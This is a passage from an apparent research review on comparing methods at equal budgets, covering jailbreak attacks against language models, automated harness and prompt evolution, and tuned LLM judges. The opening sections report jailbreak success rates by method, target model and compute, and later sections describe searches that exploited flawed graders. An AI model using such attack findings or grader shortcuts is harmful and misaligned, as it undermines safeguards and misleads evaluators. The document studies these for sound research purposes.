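|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
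| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

The rewriting attack is an elaborate method that clearly kept its advantage under equal budgets. It led at every budget, and on the first set of requests it averaged 98.7% with only 3.9 target calls per request. The other six model-driven attacks averaged between 27.7% and 70.3% on that set, all below repeated sampling at 81.3%. Simple attacks also varied widely, with one set of eight templates averaging 90.7% and another set of eight averaging 24.1%.

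These averages depend heavily on the choice of target models, and a different mix could have put either attack ahead. With 100 calls on the first set, tree search beat repeated sampling 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o but lost 22.5% to 71.0% on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

The rewriting attack also makes more calls to its attacker model, which a count of target calls leaves out. To reach 60% success on Llama 3.1 8B, it needed a budget of one target call but made an average of 17.5 attacker calls. The refinement attack needed a budget of 13 target calls and averaged 7.1 attacker calls. The attacker count excludes calls to a separate model that checks each rewritten request, so it understates how many model calls the rewriting attack makes. No model-driven attack needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success.

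Repeated sampling did much worse on three later models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Within 20 calls it averaged 7.0%, while tree search averaged 35.0% and rewriting 35.3%. A stricter judge cannot explain all of the drop, because repeated sampling still reached 33% and 36% on the two gpt-oss models under the same judge and budget. The rewriting attack also lost its large lead over tree search. He and colleagues did not test these three models with 100 calls, the budget at which repeated sampling had caught up on older models, so it is unknown whether it would catch up here.

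### Longer conversations and attacks that learn

The study by He and colleagues tested only attacks in which each prompt starts a new conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, studied five attacks that build towards a harmful request over several turns. The published versions allow different numbers of turns, retries and sampled strategies. When Zhang and colleagues gave all five attacks the same limits, some lost much of their advantage and the ranking changed. The ranking also changed when they scored the same conversations with a different judge.

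They then replaced the attacks' components one at a time, which better shows where an advantage comes from. The component that writes the prompts accounted for most of the variation in success. Revising failed prompts and deciding when to retry or start over had moderate effects. Sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could do about as well as using a model to invent a range of strategies, provided that the prompt writer was strong and the rules for retrying were effective. Repeated sampling is therefore a strong baseline in longer conversations too, though here it means repeating a capable attack rather than a plain request.

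*Red-TTT* (2026) reports that refinement and tree search also did worse than independent sampling when each method got 120 queries. However, it found that an attack that kept training its attacker model beat an otherwise matched version that did not learn.

### Do the conclusions hold at equal compute?

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared optimisation, self-refinement, sampling and genetic search attacks by FLOPs instead of target calls. For each attack, it fitted a curve that rises quickly with compute and then levels off. Prompting-based attacks tended to achieve more per FLOP than optimisation. They also made more progress when both started from the same point, so their advantage does not come only from using less compute per step.

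*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared a gradient-based attack, a refinement attack and a template attack, giving each up to ten attempts on each of 200 requests. It calculated how much compute each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests, including the compute used by the target, the attacker and the judge. The table gives results for four of the targets, including two versions of Tulu 3 from different stages of its training, with compute in trillions of FLOPs per request.

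| Target | Success in ten attempts: gradient / refinement / template | Compute to reach 50%: gradient / refinement / template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% / 97% / 94% | 400 / 39 / 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% / 98% / 86% | not reached / 31 / 21 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 52% / 75% / 67% | 521 / 80 / 41 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 54% / 79% / 90% | 504 / 72 / 26 |

Refinement had the highest success rate after ten attempts on three of the nine models attacked directly. The template attack reached a 50% success rate with the least compute on all nine, mainly because refinement also has to run an attacker model at every step.

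The choice of unit does not fully explain this reversal. An attack can be the most efficient at reaching 50% success and still level off below its rival, so the rankings in the two halves of the table would sometimes differ even if both used target calls. The ten-attempt limit is also unusually low for the gradient-based attack, which had 500 steps in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. Its success rates here therefore do not show what it could achieve in a full run, although ten steps require many times as much computation as ten template attempts.

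Beyer and colleagues studied how an attack should divide a fixed amount of compute between improving its prompt and sampling responses. They tested five published attacks on four open-weight models, keeping the attacks' original optimisation settings. The standard versions sampled a single response at the end. Moving some of the compute from optimisation to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points at equal FLOPs, and sometimes achieved the same success rate with only a hundredth of the compute. A new attack that beat one of the standard versions might therefore have done so only because that version divided its compute poorly.

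On Llama 3.1 8B, plain sampling succeeded on 46% of requests with 50 responses and 65% with 1,000. The gradient-based attack reached 79% with only 50 responses, after 250 optimisation steps. Optimisation is clearly better if target responses are the scarce resource, but each step uses an estimated 92 responses' worth of compute, so 250 steps use as much compute as 23,000 responses. Nobody ran plain sampling that long. Its failure rate fell from 54% to 35% between 50 and 1,000 responses, and if each 20-fold increase in responses kept cutting failures by the same proportion, success would reach about 78% at 23,000. This extrapolates from two points, and repeated sampling may never succeed on some requests. Still, the attack's 14-point advantage over 1,000 plain samples could largely reflect extra compute.

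### Equal attempts without equal tuning

He et al., Ehghaghi et al. and Beyer et al. all ran their attacks at fixed settings without matching the tuning budgets, so their comparisons are only partial tuned-baseline controls. An attack designed for 20 calls may need different settings to make good use of 100.

The choice of attacker model can matter a lot. He and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter attacker for every model-driven attack. When they switched to another model of about the same size, one attack's average success on the first set of requests rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, though most of the others changed by 5 points or less. A larger attacker might change the results more. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs and finds that more capable models are better attackers and that success drops sharply once the target is more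 capable than the attacker. A 7-billion-parameter attacker is therefore a poor test of what model-driven methods can do against GPT-5, and their lead over repeated sampling on that model could be larger than He and colleagues measured.

Repeated sampling needs tuning too. Beyer and colleagues found that its success on Llama 3.1 8B fell sharply when they set the randomness too high, because the responses became incoherent. A researcher who runs this baseline at one arbitrary setting may make a new attack look better than it is.

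Template attacks benefit from earlier work that isn't counted in either calls or FLOPs. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack, however long people had spent finding them. It adds that developers are likely to train newer models against such templates, so the benefit may not last. By contrast, He and colleagues include any target calls an attack makes while warming up in its total, which is strict on a method that could reuse what it learns on thousands of later requests.

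Dodge and colleagues' principle that a win is more convincing when the winner had less tuning applies here. Repeated sampling has few settings and no attacker model to instruct, so its lead over six more elaborate attacks at 100 calls is good evidence that those attacks, as published, waste many of their calls on the older targets. It is weaker evidence about the ideas behind the attacks, because their inventors had tuned the attacks for other models and budgets. The rewriting attack's lead over repeated sampling is too large to dismiss, but some of it may come from the work that went into its prompts.

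*Claudini* (2026) is one of the few studies that also tuned the baselines. It gave each of 25 existing attacks 100 tuning trials and compared them with newly generated attacks at equal FLOPs on held-out targets. Tuning narrowed the gap between the existing and new attacks but did not close it.

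## Do automatically searched pipelines beat simple baselines with the same budget?

In *Claudini*, an automated search by AI agents found attacks that outperformed tuned older ones. Developers use similar searches to improve prompts, harnesses and programs that write software tests. Typically, a language model reads the records of earlier attempts and proposes changes, and the search keeps those that seem to help, as in the agent evolution that Zeng and colleagues studied.

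An automated search attempts each task many times. As with repeated attacks, the extra attempts can raise the score even if none of the changes to the prompt or harness helped. The natural baseline is therefore repeated sampling, which keeps the prompt or harness fixed, makes the same number of attempts and picks the best. Another simple baseline is sequential refinement, in which the model sees its previous attempt and tries to improve it.

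Most of the evidence comes from capability benchmarks, which measure how well models do tasks such as programming or mathematics, and it may not apply to red teaming. The main exception is a study of software tests, which are an automated evaluation method.

### Five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods, each given five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All four started from a minimal harness with a single tool for running commands. Parallel sampling made five independent attempts with this harness, and sequential refinement based each attempt on the last. Harness evolution produced five versions of one harness for all the tasks and tried each version once per task. Harness scaling rewrote the harness separately for each task.

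The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Unit tests automatically check whether a task is solved.

| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests, main score | With unit tests, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
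| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, the model chose among its five parallel attempts, and harness evolution used its last version. Parallel sampling beat harness evolution by 4.9 points. Harness evolution also did slightly worse than a single attempt with the starting harness. Its worst result was with GPT-5.4, whose score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

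The 12.3-point gap with unit tests is less informative. Parallel sampling chose its answer using the same tests that graded it, so its 82.0% counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. Harness evolution's 69.7% is for single attempts. Scoring both methods on whether any of five attempts passed reduces the gap to 3.0 points, nearly all of it from GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution solved more tasks than parallel sampling, 89.3% to 87.1%.

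The budgets match in number of attempts, but harness evolution probably used more tokens than parallel sampling because it also needs a model to diagnose failures and rewrite the harness. On the other hand, five versions is a short search, and a longer one might have found a better harness.

An evolved harness can also be reused on new tasks with one attempt each, whereas parallel sampling needs several. To test whether the improvements carry over, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on ten more and tested it on the remaining 34. The starting and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2%. Compared with the starting harness, the evolved one scored 1.2 points higher with Claude Opus 4.6, 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini and the same with GPT-5.4.

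Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to the training tasks. Poor selection is another possible reason, since there were only ten validation tasks, each worth 10 points. The test was also small. If scores vary as much as Zeng and colleagues measured on this benchmark, the 95% interval for the average difference would extend at least 5 points either side of zero, so the evolved harness could be a few points better or worse on new tasks.

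### Long games, where changing the harness helped

Wang and colleagues suspected that a better harness could improve results only a little on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. They therefore tried two sets of long games. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar visual games by playing them, and is scored on how efficiently it does so compared with people.

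Each method had 2,000 actions and started from VISTA, an existing harness for these games, with its memory feature switched off. Sequential refinement kept this harness fixed, while harness scaling let the agent write its own notes, skills and tools as it played. Across 25 games, harness scaling raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative gain of about 80% for both.

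Part of this gain came from restoring the memory feature that the published version of VISTA already had. With memory alone, the scores were 59.3 and 25.9. Letting the agent change the rest of the harness improved on those scores by 31% and 47%, which is still a large gain.

In 12-hour runs on five games from a second benchmark, EdgeBench, harness scaling beat sequential refinement by 13% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 9% with GPT-5.4. This evidence is weaker because there were two runs per game, and harness scaling was ahead in only seven of the ten combinations of model and game.

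Wang and colleagues think harness changes helped because the games are difficult, unfamiliar and rich in feedback. But each game got its own harness, so these results do not show that a harness evolved for one game works on others. The comparisons also left out parallel sampling, the strongest baseline on Terminal-Bench when there were no unit tests.

### One sentence in place of a search

Some searches have produced gains of 10 to 40 points over the unevolved agent, too large to be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks, using three models. For each gain, they chose the search-produced instruction that seemed most responsible and added it to the unevolved agent as a single rule, usually one sentence long. Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

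Most of these rules worked because the grader had a flaw. The SpreadsheetBench grader read formula cells without calculating them, so every formula counted as an empty cell, and the rule was to write plain values. For AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the grader accepted only a bare integer. In LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test, 85 of 177 questions had an option saying that one of the others was correct but a stronger result could be proven, and that option was always the right answer.

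Zeng and colleagues then repaired the flawed graders and rescored the same evolved agents. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows results on six benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark | Unevolved, original grader | Evolved, original grader | Unevolved plus one rule, original grader | Unevolved, repaired grader | Evolved, repaired grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 35.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
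| AIME 2025 | 11.5 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| DocVQA | 73.1 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| OfficeQA | 35.5 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| HotpotQA | 51.2 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 89.2 |

On LiveMathematicianBench, the rule recovered only about a quarter of the gain because the model often didn't follow it. When the "stronger result" option was correct, the model chose it 27% of the time with the rule and 92% of the time with the evolved instructions. The search had found both a shortcut and wording that made the model use it, since the evolved instructions explained the advice and repeated it just before the final answer.

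Zeng and colleagues wrote each rule in the one-rule test after reading what the search had found, so the test is not a tuned baseline. It shows that the useful part of the evolved text was short, but not that ordinary tuning would have found it. They also reran two of the text-based searches with repaired graders, which gives better evidence that the agents had not become more capable. On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, these searches gained at most 1.9 points, except for one gain of 5.8 points that came from avoiding functions the repaired grader could not calculate.

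Some gains were real. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, a gain of 5 to 8 points remained after the repair because the evolved agent retrieved more of the relevant articles. The gains on HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, also came from better retrieval, and the audit found no flaw in its grader. A single rule recovered less than half of the HoVer gain with two of the three models.

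Two harness searches also gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with no known flaw in its grading. But the starting agent could remember only its last two steps, and a run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. Ordinary tuning of the baseline could have found a better value for it without searching the whole harness.

### Software tests that seemed to catch more faults

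A flawed reference can make an evaluation method look better than it is. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that read a programming problem and write tests for proposed solutions. Each test consists of an input and its expected output. The models often got the expected output wrong, so the researchers took it from one program that the benchmark had accepted as correct, which is a common shortcut.

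The evolutionary method called the model once for up to three inputs and made six altered copies by fixed rules. It then selected up to three tests from these candidates to catch as many faulty programs as possible in one group. The final score was the share of faulty programs in a separate group that the selected tests caught.

Evolution appeared to raise this score by 10.6 to 13.4 points over the original tests. But many of the altered inputs broke the rules of the programming problem, so they had no correct output. The accepted program still produced an output for them, and any faulty program whose output differed counted as caught. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the selected tests on the other accepted programs and discarded every test on which the programs disagreed or failed.

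| Tasks and model | Apparent gain from evolution | Gain after the audit | Lead of resampling over evolution after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, Qwen2.5 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| Development, Qwen3.5 | 13.4 | −1.5 | 9.7 |
| External, Qwen2.5 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| External, Qwen3.5 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The audit rejected a few valid inputs along with the invalid ones. Two reviewers independently examined 300 of the rejected inputs without knowing which method had produced them. From these judgements, Liang and colleagues estimated that both reviewers would call about 94% of all rejected inputs invalid and about 4% valid.

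The resampling baseline in the last column and evolution each had up to nine candidates, but resampling used three model calls and evolution used one. Resampling's lead therefore shows that fresh inputs from the model were better than altered copies, but not that they were better for the same number of model calls. Evolution and the original three tests used one call each, so the fair comparison is between those two, and evolution's audited gain over the original tests was between −1.5 and 2.2 points.

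Liang and colleagues also tried a loop in which the model saw which faulty programs each of its earlier tests had caught. They compared it with a placebo loop that used the same prompts and a similar amount of feedback, but shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the tests. On 138 held-out tasks, the loop with real feedback did about 9.4 points worse than plain resampling with Qwen2.5 and 4.8 points better with Qwen3.5. The placebo had nearly the same effect, and real feedback beat it by only 2.0 points with Qwen2.5 and 0.3 with Qwen3.5. Most of the change therefore came from the loop itself or from the general information about progress that the placebo still contained. A comparison with resampling alone would have suggested that feedback helps Qwen3.5, the stronger model.

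Liang and colleagues required the whole 95% interval for the difference between real and placebo feedback to lie within 2 points of zero before calling the two equivalent. The intervals were 0.08 to 3.88 for Qwen2.5 and −1.41 to 2.03 for Qwen3.5, so both results were inconclusive, though Qwen3.5 exceeded the limit by only 0.03 points. This rule is stricter than the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which uses a 90% interval. For Qwen3.5, the 90% interval would be roughly −1.2 to 1.7, which is within the limit.

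### Equal numbers of programs, unequal numbers of tokens

AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind, improved several mathematical bounds by evolving programs. Researchers usually compare such methods by the number of programs each one proposes. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that this gives evolution a much larger token budget than independent sampling. Each evolutionary proposal used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompt contains the current program and some earlier ones, while an independent sample needs only the task description and used 4,000 to 6,000.

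One study compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five optimisation tasks. With the same number of tokens, each evolutionary method's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's on four of the tasks. On the fifth, a geometry problem, it was 23% to 28% higher.

Changing the budget's unit between programs and tokens accounts for little of this. After the researchers excluded programs that exploited the scorer, evolution's average lead was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens. The exclusions mattered far more on one task, scheduling 300 database transactions. The scorer accepted a program that scheduled only three of them, which gave one method a score five times as high as sampling's. Without such programs, the method's lead was 2%.

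A longer search might favour evolution. Oved and colleagues had only enough independent samples to compare the two methods up to about a fifth of the tokens used in their evolutionary runs. By then, sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pattern for programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Over 64 proposals, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. That study gave both methods the same number of proposals, so evolution may have used more tokens.

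The best evolutionary method can also change with the budget. In one task in *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the method that looked worst in a single run was the best when each method had forty runs.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, instead matched spending, giving each method $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on four problems. A sequential baseline, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, did at least as well on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the result for any single problem is uncertain.

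The setup of a problem could matter more than the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, all three methods improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 (lower is better). The prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints, but in one of three with a plain prompt. If only the new method gets the hints, the comparison measures the effect of the hints as well as the search.

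Gideoni and colleagues also searched for better agent designs for competition mathematics. A simple majority vote among several answers beat every design the searches selected. The searches relied on validation scores from only three evaluations, and the selected designs scored lower when the researchers measured them again with ten.

### Language models against classical tuners

Classical tuning algorithms are an obvious baseline when the search is for numerical settings. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared them with LLM-based search on training a small language model. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, in trials of up to five minutes, and three separate runs. Some methods could change only 14 settings, while others could edit the training code. The table shows the lowest prediction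 error each method reached in a run, averaged over its three runs. The starting settings had an error of about 0.991.

| Method | Language model used | What it could change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE, a classical tuner | None | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES, a classical tuner | None | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Random search | None | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| LLAMBO, reimplemented from its paper | Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9862 |
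| Agent | Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent | Qwen3.5 27B | Training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Training code | 0.9770 |
| Centaur, a hybrid | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

When only the 14 settings could be changed, the classical tuners clearly did better than the language models. One reason was that many choices of these settings make training run out of memory, which happened in 48% of LLAMBO's trials and 56% of random trials, but only 11% of TPE's. LLAMBO's language model had access to its earlier failures but did not learn to avoid them reliably.

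Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.0002 of TPE by editing the code, which is too close to say which is better because results typically varied by 0.002 to 0.003 between runs. Centaur did best. It uses CMA-ES to run the search but takes about 30% of the proposals from a language model that is shown what CMA-ES has learned so far. Its lead of 0.0029 over TPE is promising, but three runs per method are too few to be confident in it.

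The comparison covers only one training task, and its 24-hour budget doesn't count running the language models, which favours them over the classical tuners. A developer tuning a baseline's numerical settings therefore has good reason to start with a classical tuner, but such tuners cannot rewrite a prompt or a harness on their own.

### Spreading a budget across harnesses or components

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search harnesses, which differ in how they divide their budget, on 12 combinations of language model and mathematical problem. All had the same number of model responses. The baseline repeatedly asked the model to improve the best program so far. The strongest alternative did the same 80% of the time and otherwise started from a randomly chosen earlier program. Its advantage over the baseline had a p-value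 of 0.023, which rose to 0.68 after correcting for the number of harnesses tested. The full versions of OpenEvolve, a popular evolutionary system, ranked lowest.

This does not show that the harnesses are equivalent, since most had only five runs per combination and some did much better than the baseline on particular problems. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried starting several harnesses at once and dropping the weaker ones partway through. They simulated this with a budget of five full runs by resampling runs they had already collected. The best schedule started 12 harnesses, cut them to five, then two, then one, and scored 85.75 on average. Five runs of the baseline scored 84.35, and five randomly chosen harnesses without cuts scored 84.54.

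Every schedule reported in the main comparison beat the baseline, so the advantage does not depend on choosing the best one afterwards. But more than 60% of the average gain comes from one combination, a geometry problem with a 3-billion-parameter model, where the score rose from 24.5 to 35.1.

A search may not work at all if its budget is divided too finely. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided an agent's instructions into four parts: role, strategy, action format, and rules for checking and correcting itself. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and tested the results on 134 ALFWorld tasks.

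| What the search changed | Attempts used in the search | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 64.2% |
| All the instructions as one text | 64 | 64.2% |
| Four parts, 16 attempts each | 64 | 65.7% |
| Self-correction rules only | 32 | 76.1% |
| Self-correction rules only | 64 | 72.4% |

The search algorithm first compares a change with the current version on a few tasks, then tests promising changes on a larger validation set. Sixteen attempts per part were too few to complete this process, so the four-part search accepted no changes and returned the original agent. The 1.5-point difference between their scores is therefore noise. When the whole budget went to the self-correction rules, the search found useful advice, such as not repeating an action that had no effect.

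The gain from 32 attempts was statistically significant, but the smaller gain from 64 was not (p = 0.07). A similar search on WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, found nothing useful even when it concentrated on the self-correction rules. The ALFWorld comparison also leaves out the attempts used to identify these rules as the important part. To do this, Nguyen and colleagues ran a separate 32-attempt search on each of the four parts and compared the results on the test tasks. Those searches used 128 attempts in total, twice the budget of the four-part search.

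## Do new judges and auditing agents beat well-tuned ordinary ones?

A judge, like an agent's harness, has parts that developers can change separately: the underlying model, the prompt, the temperature and the verdict format. New judges often differ from old ones in several of these at once. Two popular benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, both use a judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, point out that the two differ in judge model, prompt, scoring format and test questions. If one benchmark's rankings match human rankings more closely, any of these four differences could be the reason.

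### A search through 4,480 judges

Salinas and colleagues searched the settings of ordinary judges rather than proposing a new kind. They built 80 prompts from five verdict formats and four yes-or-no choices: whether to show the judge an example, ask for its own answer to the question, ask for an explanation, and require output in JSON, a structured data format. They combined these prompts with seven open-weight models, four temperatures, and two ways of judging each pair of answers (once, or averaged over both orders), for a total of 80 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 4,480 configurations.

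The goal was to match the verdicts of people who had compared two models' answers to the same question and either picked one or called a tie. All 4,480 configurations judged 400 of these comparisons. The best 1,200 configurations then judged 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 of those judged 3,548. Both selections were based on agreement and cost. Another 3,000 comparisons were held out for a final test. Eliminating weak configurations early reduced the number of verdicts from 15.9 million to 4.7 million.

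Salinas and colleagues estimate that their search cost about $2,000, compared with over $2 million for the usual method, which is to have each judge score about 20 models on a whole benchmark and compare the resulting ranking with a human one. On AlpacaEval, the usual method takes 16,100 verdicts per judge, about 16 times as many as the search used on average. The remaining factor of about 64 comes from the price per verdict, which is about 3 cents in the AlpacaEval estimate and a twentieth of a cent with the open-weight models. With those models, the usual method would have cost roughly $34,000. A team that has to tune an expensive closed judge would therefore probably save much less.

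Measuring agreement on single comparisons also distinguishes judges better than comparing rankings does. Over 6,500 verdicts each, judges based on Qwen2.5 32B and 72B agreed with people 48% and 50% of the time (standard errors of 0.6 points). Their rank correlations with human ratings were 0.90 and 0.88 (standard errors of 0.05 and 0.07), too close to tell which judge was better.

### Which settings mattered

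Salinas and colleagues looked for what good judges had in common by counting how often each setting appeared among the 100 configurations that agreed most with people, separately for small and large models. The choice of model mattered most, and larger models were generally better. The verdict format mattered almost as much, and the best was a score from 0 to 10 for each answer. Low temperatures and averaging over both orders of the answers also helped. An example helped large models but hurt small ones, and JSON made little difference.

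Asking the judge for an explanation or for its own answer made it worse. Arena-Hard's prompt asks for the judge's own answer, so copying it may weaken a baseline that runs on one of these models. The search did not include reasoning models, which Salinas and colleagues warn could change the conclusions.

An untuned judge can be a very weak baseline. With a default prompt, Qwen2.5 judges under 7 billion parameters did not beat a rule that always prefers the longer answer.

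### Tuned judges against published ones

Salinas and colleagues picked the configuration with the highest validation agreement in each of three size classes and compared these three with published judges. PandaLM and JudgeLM are models trained as judges, while the Arena-Hard judge is a general model with a prompt. Rank correlation here measures how closely a judge's ranking of 20 models matches human ratings.

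| Judge | Agreement on held-out comparisons | Agreement on PandaLM's test set | Rank correlation on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer the longer answer | 42% | 60% | 0.50 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 38% | 62% | |
| PandaLM, 70B | | 67% | |
| JudgeLM, 7B | 42% | | |
| Arena-Hard prompt with GPT-4o mini | 50% | | |
| Arena-Hard prompt with GPT-4 | | | 0.90 |
| Tuned, small | 45% | 67% | 0.81 |
| Tuned, medium | 47% | 78% | 0.93 |
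| Tuned, large | 49% | 76% | 0.86 |

The tuned judges beat the specially trained ones, even on PandaLM's own test set, though the small tuned judge only tied with the 70-billion-parameter PandaLM there. But the tuned judges had newer, better models and a larger tuning budget, and nobody retuned the published judges. The result therefore does not show that prompting is better than training.

The results are too close to tell whether the tuned judges are better than the Arena-Hard judge. The held-out scores of 49% and 50% each have a standard error of about 1 point, and the correlations of 0.93 and 0.90 come from only 20 models. The tuned judges' clearest advantage is price. The medium one costs $0.48 per 1,000 verdicts, compared with $1.20 for the Arena-Hard prompt with GPT-4o mini and about $50 with GPT-4.

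The test also doesn't show how much the search contributed, because it did not include the same models with a default prompt. In the earlier experiment on model size, Qwen2.5 judges with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and a default prompt agreed with people 45%, 48% and 50% of the time. The tuned small, medium and large judges scored 45%, 47% and 49%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different samples and the test questions had been filtered for difficulty and clarity, but much of the tuned judges' agreement may come from the models they run on.

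### A tuned judge as the default

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, made this kind of tuned judge easy to use as a baseline. Their software, released in August 2026, runs several judge benchmarks with any judge model and uses the 0-to-10 scoring format from the search by default. If the two answers score s(A) and s(B), the probability that B is better is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (s(B) − s(A)))).

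A 5-point lead therefore counts as an 82% chance of being better. JudgeArena did not repeat the search on newer models. Its own benchmark runs also presented each pair to the judge in only one order, although averaging over both orders had helped in the original search.

Lushtaku and colleagues ran some models with both the tuned prompt and an older one, which separates the effect of the prompt from that of the model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

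| Model | Prompt | Kappa (95% interval) | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Tuned | 0.17 (0.13–0.20) | $0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Arena-Hard | 0.16 (0.12–0.19) | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Tuned | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | $0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | AlpacaEval | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | $0.38 |

Changing the prompt barely affected agreement, while changing the model made a larger difference. If a paper had tested the tuned prompt on Gemini and compared it with the AlpacaEval prompt on GPT-5.4 nano, the new prompt would have seemed to raise kappa from 0.11 to 0.17.

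The tuned judge did have an advantage when Lushtaku and colleagues used its verdicts to estimate Elo ratings, which summarise how often each model wins. Its estimates were within 54 points of the human-based ratings on average. Converting its scores into plain wins and losses made the error significantly larger, so part of the benefit came from recording how much better one answer was than the other.

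It is too early to tell whether new judge papers will adopt a tuned baseline. JudgeArena is only a few months old, and there seems to be no survey of how often judge papers use one. Of the six evaluation frameworks that Lushtaku and colleagues compared, only their own included a tuned judge, so a researcher who takes a baseline from one of the others gets an untuned one.

### What a judge can learn from its labels

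Tuning a judge requires labels for the correct verdicts, and people often disagree about them. When Lushtaku and colleagues relabelled 200 comparisons themselves, their kappa with the original annotators was only 0.2. They write that their judges exceed this figure, but the highest kappa in their English results is 0.17. Either way, the best judges agree with the annotators about as well as another person does, so further improvement is hard to measure.

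Random label errors make good and bad configurations look more alike. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, and two judges are right on 90% and 80% of comparisons. They will agree with the labels on only 70% and 65%. The gap between them halves, so the search needs about four times as many labels to detect it. Without those extra labels, the search will more often choose a judge that scored well by luck.

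More labels do not help if the annotators share a bias. If they favour long answers regardless of quality, tuning rewards judges that do the same. A new judge and a tuned baseline would both learn this preference, and a test with labels from similar annotators would count it as accuracy. On PandaLM's test set, always choosing the longer answer gives 60% agreement, compared with 67% for GPT-4. Some longer answers are probably better, so we cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the preference is bias. Salinas and colleagues checked for position bias and found that judges with higher agreement changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places. They did not check whether tuning had strengthened the preference for length.

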